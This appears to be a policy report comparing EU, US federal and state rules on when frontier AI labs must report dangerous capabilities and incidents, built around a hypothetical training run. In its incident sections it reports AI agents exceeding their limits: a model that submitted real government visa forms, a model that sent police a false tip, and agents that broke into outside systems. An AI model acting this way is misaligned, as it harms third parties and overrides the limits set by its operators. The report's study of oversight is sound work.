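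The most promising route is for the AI Office to request test results. Signatories must keep a detailed, current description of their evaluations and results ready for the Office, and that part of the code doesn't limit requests to released models. An official who knows from the framework that the lab tests at the end of pre-training could ask on day 101 for the results. A standing request for every such result would come close to requiring labs to report whenever they test. The lab might object that the AI Act doesn't cover an unreleased model, and the Office's small safety team would have to read whatever arrived.

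### Quarterly summaries in the United States

California requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary every three months of "any assessment" they have made of the catastrophic risks of using their own frontier models internally, according to the text of SB 53 quoted by Kodama and Chen. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also require summaries every three months by default, sent to the Commerce Department, but an Under Secretary would have to agree to any other schedule.

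These duties cover internal deployment, which many earlier proposals overlooked, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). But a quarterly summary of risks from internal use is narrower than a report on everything the lab has found in training. The hacking ability in the illustrative run belongs in the summary only if it bears on the model's use inside the lab. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define internal use, so a lab could argue that a model still in post-training, which only its testers have worked with, isn't yet in use.

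The word "any" in the California text is another weakness because, read literally, it leaves a lab that assessed nothing during the quarter with nothing to summarise. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring the lab to follow its own safety framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use (DLA Piper, 2025). But if the framework provides for one assessment a year, three of the four summaries could be empty. The FRONTIER Act calls for a summary of "an assessment", which seems to presuppose that the lab has made one. A better text would require every summary to list the tests the lab ran that quarter, the models it tested, and any planned tests it skipped.

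A fixed date is at least easy to enforce, since an official can see that a report is missing without inside knowledge. Under SB 53, failing to send a required document can cost a lab up to $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act has the same maximum but counts each day as a separate violation, so a summary 30 days late could in theory cost $30 million.

The FRONTIER Act would also require the very largest developers to hire a licensed outside assessor, who would report at least every six months and more often if the risks called for it. The assessor would send each report to the lab and the Under Secretary at the same time, and would have to describe any limits on access. Reports six months apart would be too infrequent to give useful warning of a capability that appears and reaches customers within 110 days. They would be more useful for checking whether the lab's own quarterly summaries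 had been candid.

New York will add its own requirements in January. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists risk assessments and disclosures to the government among the duties of large developers. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, while California's law has no such limit.

### Disclosing how AI helps to build AI

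Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy non-profit in Washington, wants labs to report regularly on how their research is changing. On 26 October, DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reported on an ARI framework that would make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had described how such a duty could work.

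Under the August plan, labs would file confidential quarterly reports on the automation of their AI research, and an extra report within four business days of discovering a material change. The plan covers labs that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model intended to use at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The main figures would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of compute that goes to AI systems working autonomously. Labs' own estimates of the researcher hours saved by AI would be supplementary. In each report, labs would also give the share of autonomous work that a person examined, and state whether supervisors had enough time and information to check it properly.

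Suppose that autonomous agents use 10% of a lab's research compute in one quarter and 35% in the next, while the share of their output that staff check falls from 40% to 8%. If the lab reported these figures, officials could see the change without deciding whether a particular model had crossed a capability threshold. Such reports would have shown officials some of the facts behind Anthropic's November announcement, though they would not have supplied the forecast missing from it.

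ARI gives this area its own reports because faster AI research could speed up every other dangerous capability, and because human oversight tends to weaken as automation grows. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, supports the case for looking inside labs before release. It found that labs often use new models for AI research before releasing them. It also called increasing automation a potential source of major strategic surprise, though experts disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were.

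The figures could still be misleading. Agents can use a lot of compute on experiments that lead nowhere, so their share of compute doesn't measure progress. A lab could also count work as supervised because an employee approves thousands of results a day, which is presumably why ARI wants to know whether the volume leaves time for real checking. These reports also wouldn't reveal the hacking ability that appears on day 110. For cyberattacks and weapons, ARI would instead have each lab's safety framework specify when the lab will notify the federal government, which would set minimum standards for the frameworks.

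ARI would not penalise a lab merely for a truthful report. But a report could lead to an examination, and the examination's findings could count against the lab if they showed it had broken its own framework. This protection is much weaker than the safe harbour in Moran's bill.

ARI adapted the reports from the quarterly and event-driven filings that American listed companies make. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, also borrow from securities law, but want companies to disclose AI's material impacts rather than "abstract capabilities". That rule is sensible for investors, who care about a company's performance and risks. It suits governments less well, because a model that could help someone attack a power grid may not have affected the company's accounts by the time officials need to know about it.

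### Compute, calendar and stage schedules compared

To compare schedules, suppose the illustrative lab must test its model at every scheduled point and report the results the same day, and that a test finds the hacking ability whenever it is measurable. Real tests are slower and less reliable, so the delays below are minimums.

If labs report at every fourfold increase in compute, counted back from the end of pre-training, the reports fall on about days 2, 6, 25 and 100. The argument for this spacing is that models tend to improve with each multiplication of compute rather than with each extra day of training. On the invented loss curve, the loss falls by 0.04 to 0.05 nats between each report and the next. But three of the four reports come in the first quarter of pre-training, when the model is weakest, and the last two are 75 days apart.

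This problem affects any schedule that requires a report each time total compute grows by a fixed multiple. If a lab uses compute at a constant rate and reports at every k-fold increase, the last gap between reports takes up 1 − 1/k of pre-training, which is half for doublings. To keep the last gap in a 100-day run to ten days, the lab would have to report after every 11% increase, or about 40 times between day 2 and day 100.

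The compute schedule triggers no tests after day 100, because the next fourfold step would come at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even if post-training used as much compute per day as pre-training, the total would be only 1.6 × 10²⁷ by day 160, so the lab could release the model without testing it for the ability that appeared on day 110. A rule could avoid this by counting post-training compute separately. If the lab uses that compute at a constant rate, tests at each doubling, counted back from the end of post-training, would fall on about days 108, 115, 130 and 160, and the test on day 115 would find the ability.

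Under a quarterly schedule, the lab reports on days 90 and 180. Officials learn of the ability on day 180, which is 70 days after it became measurable, 20 days after staff began to use the model and 40 days before release. If the quarters instead ended on days 60, 150 and 240, and the rule covered only internal use, the day-150 report could leave out a model that staff would start using on day 160. The next report would come on day 240, 20 days after release. A finding that could come at any time waits an average of half the reporting interval, or about 45 days with quarterly reports and 15 with monthly ones. A lab that knows the dates can also put off a worrying test until just after a report.

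Reports at the end of each stage would come on days 100 and 160. A test at the end of pre-training is more informative than one on a copy saved halfway, because the model has been through its cooldown by then. But the lab has some control over these dates, because it could treat its last months of pre-training as a separate stage or run post-training in rounds with no obvious end.

| Schedule | Reports due on day | First to show the ability | Warning before release |
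|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold steps in total compute | 2, 6, 25, 100 | None before release | None |
| Doublings of post-training compute | 108, 115, 130, 160 | Day 115 | 105 days |
| Quarterly | 90, 180 | Day 180 | 40 days |
| Monthly | 30, 60, 90, 120 and so on | Day 120 | 100 days |
| End of each stage | 100, 160 | Day 160 | 60 days |

A combination would work better than fourfold compute steps, quarterly reports or stage reports alone. Suppose the lab has to report at the end of each stage and at least every 30 days during post-training. It would then report on days 100, 130 and 160, and officials would learn of the ability on day 130, a month before staff start using the model. This result depends on invented dates, but post-training generally deserves close attention because it can add a lot of skill while using little compute relative to pre-training. After release, reporting on a calendar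 schedule makes the most sense, because better tools can make a model more capable even when the lab does no further training.

### How many alarms would be false?

The more often labs test, the more often a test will flag a capability that the model doesn't have. Such false alarms are unlikely in a demanding test, since a model that breaks into a realistic network has shown that it can. But light tests, which labs can run often, tend to measure substitutes for the capability, such as answers to questions about software flaws, or to use a deliberately low alert level.

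If a test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, ten independent tests of harmless models have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The EU code names four main risks, so a lab that tests for each at four points in a run carries out 16 tests, which raises the chance to 56%.

How much an official should trust a positive result also depends on how likely the capability was before the test. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 checkpoints, of which 100 have the capability. If the test detects the capability 80% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 checkpoints without it, it produces 80 correct positives and 45 false ones. An official could then expect 64% of positive results to be correct.

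The test's error rates stay the same throughout training, but the prior probability that the model has a serious hacking ability changes. On day 2 it might be 1%, and a positive result would then be right only 14% of the time. If it has risen to 50% by the end of post-training, a positive result would be right 94% of the time. Early reports under a compute schedule would therefore be mostly clean results and false alarms.

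The number of false alarms would be manageable. If five labs each trained two large models a year and ran 16 tests on each, they would produce about eight false alarms a year. Following up each one with a phone call and some repeated tests would take little effort. But a single positive result from a light test should never be enough to stop a run, because halting eight training runs a year would be disastrous for the labs and would soon discredit the rule.

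A second test would rule out most of the false positives if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would flag 64 of the 80 true positives and about two of the 45 false ones, so 97% of the models flagged by both tests would have the capability. But if questions from both tests have leaked into the training data, the same model may do misleadingly well on each. If half of the false positives recurred because of shared flaws like this, the figure would fall to 74%. The second test should therefore use a different method from the first. For example, a simulated attack could follow a quiz.

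Requiring two positive results also increases the number of dangerous models missed. Of the 100 checkpoints with the capability, the first test catches 80, but only 64 test positive on both. Treating a negative second result as an all-clear would be a mistake, because a model flagged by only the first test still has a 27% chance of having the capability (assuming the tests make mistakes independently), nearly three times the original 10%.

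Graded reports would handle this better than a choice between dangerous and safe. A lab could describe a finding as preliminary, confirmed, unresolved or contradicted by stronger evidence. It would send a short confidential notice after the first positive result and follow up by a fixed date, so it couldn't delay reporting by testing indefinitely. In the illustrative run, a preliminary notice on day 130 and a follow-up within 14 days would give officials the second result by day 144, 16 days before internal use.

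Officials also need enough detail to judge the evidence. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already requires labs, at release, to describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they brought out the model's abilities, and to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. A mid-run report could be shorter, giving the number of attempts and successes, the token budget, the tools, and whether the checkpoint had been through post-training. "No successes in ten attempts with a small budget" is more useful to officials than "no dangerous capability found".

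The lab should also give a probability that the finished model will have the capability. Otherwise, a cautious lawyer could write "we cannot rule this out" in every report, and officials who read the same sentence every month would soon stop paying attention. Officials can also check probabilities against what happens. If a lab gives a figure of about 10% on twenty occasions and the capability turns up on eight of them, its forecasts are too low, and officials should assume that its next 10% is probably too low as well.

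## Should the duty begin when a capability is discovered?

Under a reporting schedule, officials have to wait until the next reporting date to learn about a new capability. In the illustrative run, a lab that reported at the end of each stage and every 30 days during post-training would tell the government about the hacking ability on day 130, ten days after finding it in its own test. A discovery rule shortens that wait because the reporting period begins when the lab learns what its model can do. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, is the clearest example because it makes a capability reportable before anything has gone wrong.

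Under the bill's seven-day deadline, the lab would have to report its day-120 finding by day 127, which is 33 days before staff start using the model and 93 days before release. The Secretary of Commerce would have to require faster reports of anything that poses an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the bill doesn't specify how much faster.

### Which capabilities would count?

The cyber clause covers capabilities that "could materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software, industrial systems or critical infrastructure. The capability must also be fast, sophisticated or large-scale enough that it could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. The day-120 finding clearly qualifies, because the clause covers what the model could do even if no one has misused it.

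But most new frontier models would fit too. Models have been completing long simulated attacks since the spring of 2026, so a lab could owe a report on almost every large model it trains, probably well before the model is finished. Officials would learn more from a report that the new model can do something its predecessors could not. The bill contains no such comparison, but the Secretary could add one in the guidelines due within 180 days of enactment. The EU code's danger tiers already work roughly this way, because a lab forecasts when it will pass the highest tier its existing models have reached.

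For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, the bill does require a comparison, because the model must be able to give uplift to people who "would not otherwise possess such capabilities". Measuring that uplift properly takes a trial with volunteers, which can last weeks, although a lab might reasonably believe the model gives uplift based on strong results from quicker tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards in 2025, it had only been unable to rule out that the model had the capability. Under Moran's text, it could have argued that it did not yet believe the model had it.

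The clause on AI research is the narrowest of the three. It applies when a covered model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI, and the lab knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. But nearly everything an AI agent does follows from a prompt. Read literally, the clause would not apply to a model that successfully planned and ran a hundred experiments because a researcher asked it to. Perhaps the drafters meant a model that needs no step-by-step guidance, but if so the text should say that. The clause also requires the model to have demonstrated the ability, so it would not have covered Anthropic's announcement in November, which was based on expectations about future models.

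The near-miss clause adds little about capabilities, but it would require labs to report some events that caused no harm. Suppose a model sends working attack code to a hospital during a test, and the attack fails only because the hospital had switched off the server that day. The lab would have to report this. If the lab's own firewall had stopped the code, the clause would not apply, even if four other safeguards had already failed, though the attempt might still be reportable as misbehaviour. The clause therefore seems too narrow to measure how close labs are coming to an accident, since officials would want to know when a lab is down to its last working safeguard.

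The bill excludes misbehaviour during a test only if the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act once deployed. But testers try to make their scenarios realistic so that the results will carry over to deployment. A more realistic test therefore weakens the lab's claim to the exclusion, and a lab that wants to avoid reporting would have to argue that its own test was unrealistic.

### Is a half-trained model a "covered model"?

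These clauses apply only if the model is a "covered model", meaning one that the Secretary has designated. The bill covers anyone who "develops or trains" such a model, so it applies before release. Whether it applies to the illustrative model on day 120 depends on how the Secretary makes the designations.

If the Secretary lists models by name, the model will almost certainly be missing from the list, because Commerce would first have to find out that it exists. If the Secretary sets a capability threshold, the test that reveals the hacking ability might also be what makes the model covered. A lab that hadn't run the test could say it had no reason to think it was training a covered model.

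A threshold based on training compute avoids both problems. If the Secretary covered every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the duty would apply to the illustrative run from day 10. A rule based on planned compute would apply from day 0. The bill allows "capability or other thresholds" and directs the Secretary to give particular weight to whether a model has the reportable capabilities or "presents a significant risk" of them. A run planned to use ten times the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold could reasonably be considered to present such a risk before anyone has tested the model. The Secretary should say so in the regulations, because otherwise the first dispute under the law may be about whether an unfinished model is covered.

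### Clocks that start with an incident

The short reporting deadlines in the state laws, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's rules on serious incidents all start when something goes wrong. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) sets out the deadlines in the state laws and explains that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident essentially as California does.

| Rule | Event that starts the clock | Time allowed | Would it cover the day-120 finding? |
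|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Reportable activity, including some capabilities | 7 days, or less if the risk is imminent or ongoing | Yes, if the model is "covered" |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (both from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No |
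| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No |

The day-120 finding falls outside the definition in the FRONTIER Act, the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, because it involves no unauthorised access to the weights, harm, loss of control or deception. The model attacked a practice network only because testers told it to. The finding might be the most important thing the lab learns all year, but it would not trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline.

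The EU's definition of a serious incident doesn't cover the discovery of a capability either. According to Fischer and Presta, a serious incident under the AI Act involves death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add cybersecurity breaches, but a successful attack on a practice network wouldn't count as a breach.

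Even real break-ins may not trigger mandatory reporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July, California officials said the incident fell short of the state's threshold. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws.

Incident rules are still worth having. An incident usually leaves logs and a victim, so officials can check whether a lab has reported it, and over time the reports show which safeguards fail repeatedly. Incident reports are also harder to dismiss than test results. But they can't replace capability reports, because the duty to report an incident begins only after it has happened.

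The FRONTIER Act has one discovery rule, but it applies to the outside assessor that each very large developer would have to hire. The assessor must send a supplementary report to the developer and the government within seven days if "emergent model capabilities" lead it to decide that an earlier favourable finding about the developer's risk controls no longer holds. The same deadline applies if the assessor's earlier recommendations are no longer adequate, or if the developer's previous response has become inaccurate.

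Suppose the assessor hears about the hacking test on day 125 and reaches this conclusion on day 130. Its report is due on day 137, and the developer must tell the government by day 158 how it will respond, two days before staff start using the model. That timing is useful, but it depends on the assessor hearing about the test. The bill gives the assessor access to records and staff "upon request" and doesn't clearly oblige the developer to volunteer a new result. If the assessor had already judged the lab's safeguards adequate for a model with this ability, no supplementary report would be due.

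### The White House directive of October 2026

A disclosure by Anthropic recently prompted the federal government to try to make incident reporting compulsory without waiting for Congress. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a U.S. visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August, and reports that Anthropic informed the department on 8 October. The department processed none of the applications.

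On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's preferred term for AI, announced that companies must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to Aydogan's summary of an Axios report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

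The directive's legal force is doubtful. The statement specified no penalties and no means of enforcement. A White House announcement can't create a legal duty for private companies without a statute behind it, and Fischer and Presta wrote seven weeks later that no federal law clearly requires labs to report breakouts. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the move a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Labs may well comply anyway, since they have little to gain from a public fight with the White House.

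A reporting process has been slow to follow. At its first formal meeting, a few days after the announcement, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a way for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a set of ten voluntary practices, one of which is to notify the government.

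*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, is more precise than the directive about what to report. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. This includes incidents during development and testing, even if they affect no one outside the lab. It also defines near-misses broadly, as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, even if something other than luck prevented it. The visa applications look like a control incident, but the day-120 finding doesn't, because the testers instructed the model to attack.

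Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that Michael was still working on a standard protocol with the companies in mid-November, and that the task force urged agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that report. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, instead describes the same meeting as a discussion of how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the task force met executives from six companies on 3 December to set safety deadlines under an accord they had signed. Federal policy has moved quickly from nothing to a demand for immediate disclosure, but labs still lack an official form, a fixed deadline or a list of what to report.

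Another case from Anthropic's disclosures shows the limits of any reporting deadline. One of its models sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that detecting and reporting the tip took roughly two months. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring would have helped much more than a rule requiring a report within seven days of discovery, or even within an hour. Similarly, the seven-day deadline in Moran's bill cannot shorten the ten days between when the hacking ability becomes measurable and when the lab tests for it.

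### When does a lab "know"?

OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month before telling the government. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

A lab that finds a dangerous capability faces the same temptation and has more excuse for giving in to it, because confidence in a test result builds gradually, whereas a break-in has either happened or not. In the illustrative run, the days after the first test might go as follows.

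| Day | What happens | Report due if the clock starts here |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | The model succeeds in three of ten attempts on an automated test | Day 127 |
| 123 | Staff read the logs and rule out a fault in the test | Day 130 |
| 131 | A different test confirms the result | Day 138 |
| 148 | Senior managers decide that the model has crossed the lab's threshold | Day 155 |

The choice of starting point moves the report by 28 days, four times the length of the seven-day deadline. With the latest starting point, officials would have only five days' warning before staff start to use the model. Settling what starts the count is therefore more important than deciding whether labs should have three days or seven.

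Waiting until the managers meet on day 148 would be hard to defend under Moran's text. They meet to decide what the lab will do about the result, but the people who ran the test have believed the result for weeks. The bill says "reasonably believes" as well as "knows", so the lab can't insist on certainty. In this example, the natural reading seems to be that the duty begins on day 123. Before then, the lab has an honest reason to doubt the result, because a model can sometimes pass a test by exploiting a bug in it.

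The bill doesn't specify whose belief counts. American courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so an engineer's knowledge would probably be enough, but the guidelines should settle the point in advance. Automated testing makes the question harder, because a high score can go unread for two weeks, and during that time nobody at the lab has any belief about it.

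The FRONTIER Act's wording is better on this point. Its 72-hour period begins when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a lab that has the facts can't delay the start of that period by putting off the conclusion. A good capability rule would cover the subject matter of Moran's bill, use this trigger, and specify that a lab has learned a test result once it is available to the lab's staff.

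Whether a result justifies "reasonable belief" will still depend on the stage of training. An early positive result is much more likely to be a false alarm, so the same score might justify no belief on day 2 and a strong one on day 150. A lab could use this to explain away an inconvenient result.

A fixed score would avoid much of the argument over when a capability was discovered. Each lab would name an alert level for each test in advance, and the reporting period would start when a result passed that level, whatever anyone believed. An auditor could then date the discovery from the test logs. Labs would be tempted to set their alert levels too high, so the government would need the power to reject those levels. A lab should also have to report a capability it discovers in another way, for instance when an employee notices the model finding serious software flaws in ordinary work.

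Early reports will contain more mistakes, and Moran's bill deals with this sensibly by requiring the first report to include only what the lab knows at the time, such as a description of the capability, the date of discovery and the likely implications. The lab must then send supplementary reports as important new information arrives. The Secretary must design the system so that labs can report promptly with incomplete facts. In the example, the lab could report the three successes by day 127, mention that staff had ruled out a fault, and send the result of the second test after day 131.

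The bill sets no date for the follow-up, but the Secretary could add the 14-day limit suggested for scheduled reports. An update would then be due by day 141, even if the question was still open.

### What could officials do with the report?

Once the report reaches the Commerce Department on day 127, the Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if it concerns an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. The Secretary could also pass the information to other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement.

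Some of the most useful responses need no power over the lab. Government testers could ask to try the model. If the model has found flaws in widely used software, officials could help the software's makers repair them before the lab releases the model. Ninety-three days is enough for many repairs, though probably not for old industrial equipment that its owners can rarely switch off. Officials could also warn the operators of power grids and hospitals without naming the lab.

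Moran's bill would let the Secretary inspect records, issue subpoenas, take sworn testimony and conduct investigations inside and outside the United States to find out whether a lab has reported properly. If a lab leaves a test result out of its report, the Secretary can require the lab to hand it over. But these powers only enforce the reporting duty. The bill does not let the Secretary halt training or delay release because the reported capability is dangerous. Its limits on how the government may use reports allow for responding to a threat, but officials would need another law to authorise the response.

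The FRONTIER Act would provide such a power, through emergency orders against models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk". A narrow order could, for example, allow training to continue but bar staff from connecting the model to the internet. An order would cover later versions of the model, unless it excluded them, and models trained after the order in substantial part on that model's outputs. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

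The definitions make "imminent catastrophic risk" a lower bar than the phrase suggests. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It is imminent if it is "present or impending". On a literal reading, this describes the risk, so the catastrophe itself can still be some way off. A strong hacking result on day 120 might therefore be enough if the lab's security was poor. The lab would reply that a model only its testers can use doesn't threaten anyone yet, and a court might find that persuasive.

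The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the lab notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip that step in a sufficiently urgent case. Suppose Commerce spends two weeks checking the report and issues a provisional order on day 141. The lab has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. If both use all their time, the ruling comes on day 181. The provisional order expires on day 186 at the latest, so the Secretary has five days to issue a final order. A final order issued on day 181 would last until day 271, well past the planned release on day 220. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, based on new findings.

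These time limits seem reasonable for the lab, which would otherwise risk losing months of work to a mistaken order, but they put considerable pressure on the government. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, and the lab knows far more about its model than Commerce does. The lab's report would be the best evidence, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require a capability report during training. Moran's bill would produce the report but wouldn't give the government the power to stop anything. Congress would need to combine the two for a finding on day 120 to lead reliably to an order before day 160.

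Someone also has to check what the lab has reported. According to Emergent, the National Security Agency and a centre within the Commerce Department already examine models before release under the voluntary arrangement of June 2026. Neither bill funds more testers. The FRONTIER Act requires an Under Secretary to review every incident report a developer submits, but its fees are meant to cover only the cost of registering companies. For very large developers, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment by a licensed outside assessor, which would save government staff some work.

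Europe's experience suggests that receiving a report is easier than checking it. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and Fischer and Presta report that the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation of an incident. The voluntary inquiries into the break-in were too limited to answer some important questions. A capability report would need a similar check sooner. To support an order on day 141, Commerce would need people with security clearance, a realistic practice network and access to the model within two weeks of receiving the lab's report.

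## Is a report before internal use or release too late?

Discovery rules depend on a lab looking for dangerous capabilities and admitting what it finds. The EU and California ask for test results at a later and simpler moment, when the lab releases its model. In the illustrative run, release comes on day 220, 110 days after the hacking ability became measurable and two months after staff began using the model. A report on day 160, just before staff began using it, would come 50 days after the ability became measurable, but no law in force clearly requires one.

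### What labs must report at release

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, so the reports it requires from January should be much the same.

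The FRONTIER Act, the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a similar report from every frontier developer. The report would have to cover each catastrophic risk assessment that the developer carried out under its safety framework. But only large developers would need a framework, so a smaller one could apparently list the model's languages and a contact address and leave out test results.

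Labs could redact trade secrets, security details and anything that might endanger the public, as long as they justified the redactions and sent the Under Secretary a complete copy. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) criticised a June OpenAI proposal that allowed similar redactions, because the lab would both write the report and decide what to withhold. Khan wanted a regulator to hold the full version so that someone could check it.

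The FRONTIER Act is less clear about updates to a model that is already on sale. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how the model is deployed, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it. Extra reinforcement learning that makes a released model much better at hacking isn't among the examples. The updated model might count as a "new" model, but the bill leaves the criteria for modifications to the Under Secretary.

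In Europe, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the lab to identify the risks before release, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the lab adds safeguards and repeats the process. The lab sends the results to the AI Office in a Model Report at release or, with an extension, soon afterwards.

None of these rules makes the lab wait after it reports. An official who reads the report on day 220 could be learning about the hacking ability while the first customers are already using it. The FRONTIER Act requires an earlier report in one case. If a lab first deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it can postpone publication, but the Under Secretary must have the report by the time that deployment begins. A lab that gave the model to a few power companies on those terms on day 200 would have to report to the government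 by that day.

### How early do governments get to test?

Officials would have more warning if they could test the model themselves before release. The White House told agencies to design a voluntary system for this in its executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who get it early partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

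The 30 days were a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14. If the illustrative lab gives trusted partners access on day 200, the three options compare as follows.

| Length of government access | First day of access | State of the model on that day |
|---|---|---|
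| 14 days | Day 186 | Finished, and in use by staff for 26 days |
| 30 days | Day 170 | Finished, and in use by staff for 10 days |
| 90 days | Day 110 | One sixth of the way through post-training |

A 90-day period would have put government testers in the lab on the first day anyone could measure the ability, but they would have spent more than half of it on an unfinished model. A period of about 60 days, starting on day 140, looks like a better compromise. Two thirds of post-training would be over, and the testers would have 20 days before staff started using the model. The order lets a developer ask the government earlier whether a model under development is covered, so a cooperative lab could ask on day 120.

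The system also covers only cyber capabilities, and even if it covered biology, 30 days would be too short for an eight-week trial. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who say the system leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models are less capable than the best American ones. But a lab can't recall weights it has published, so at the same level of danger, the case for testing before release is stronger for an open model than for a closed one.

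Outsiders can't check how the system works in practice. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Other government testers have no guaranteed time with a model before release. No statute sets a period for Britain's AISI or the U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so both depend on what the labs agree to. AISI received a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. But the European Commission confirmed an agreement on access to the original Mythos model, which Anthropic launched in April, only on 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review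 he abolished* (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The two-page text describes four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of the board oversees everyone.

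Under the accord, monitoring is supposed to happen during training as well as deployment, so the signatories accept that a company should look for danger before release. But none of the four layers involves government testing, and the reports go to the company's own directors. Even if the illustrative lab followed the accord perfectly, the Commerce Department might not hear about the day-120 finding that the lab would report to its board.

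The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. According to the text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), the White House task force on AI asked the president's science advisers to report on risks including "model control and accountability". This process could still lead to government testing before release, but the accord doesn't provide for it.

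### Proposals for compulsory testing

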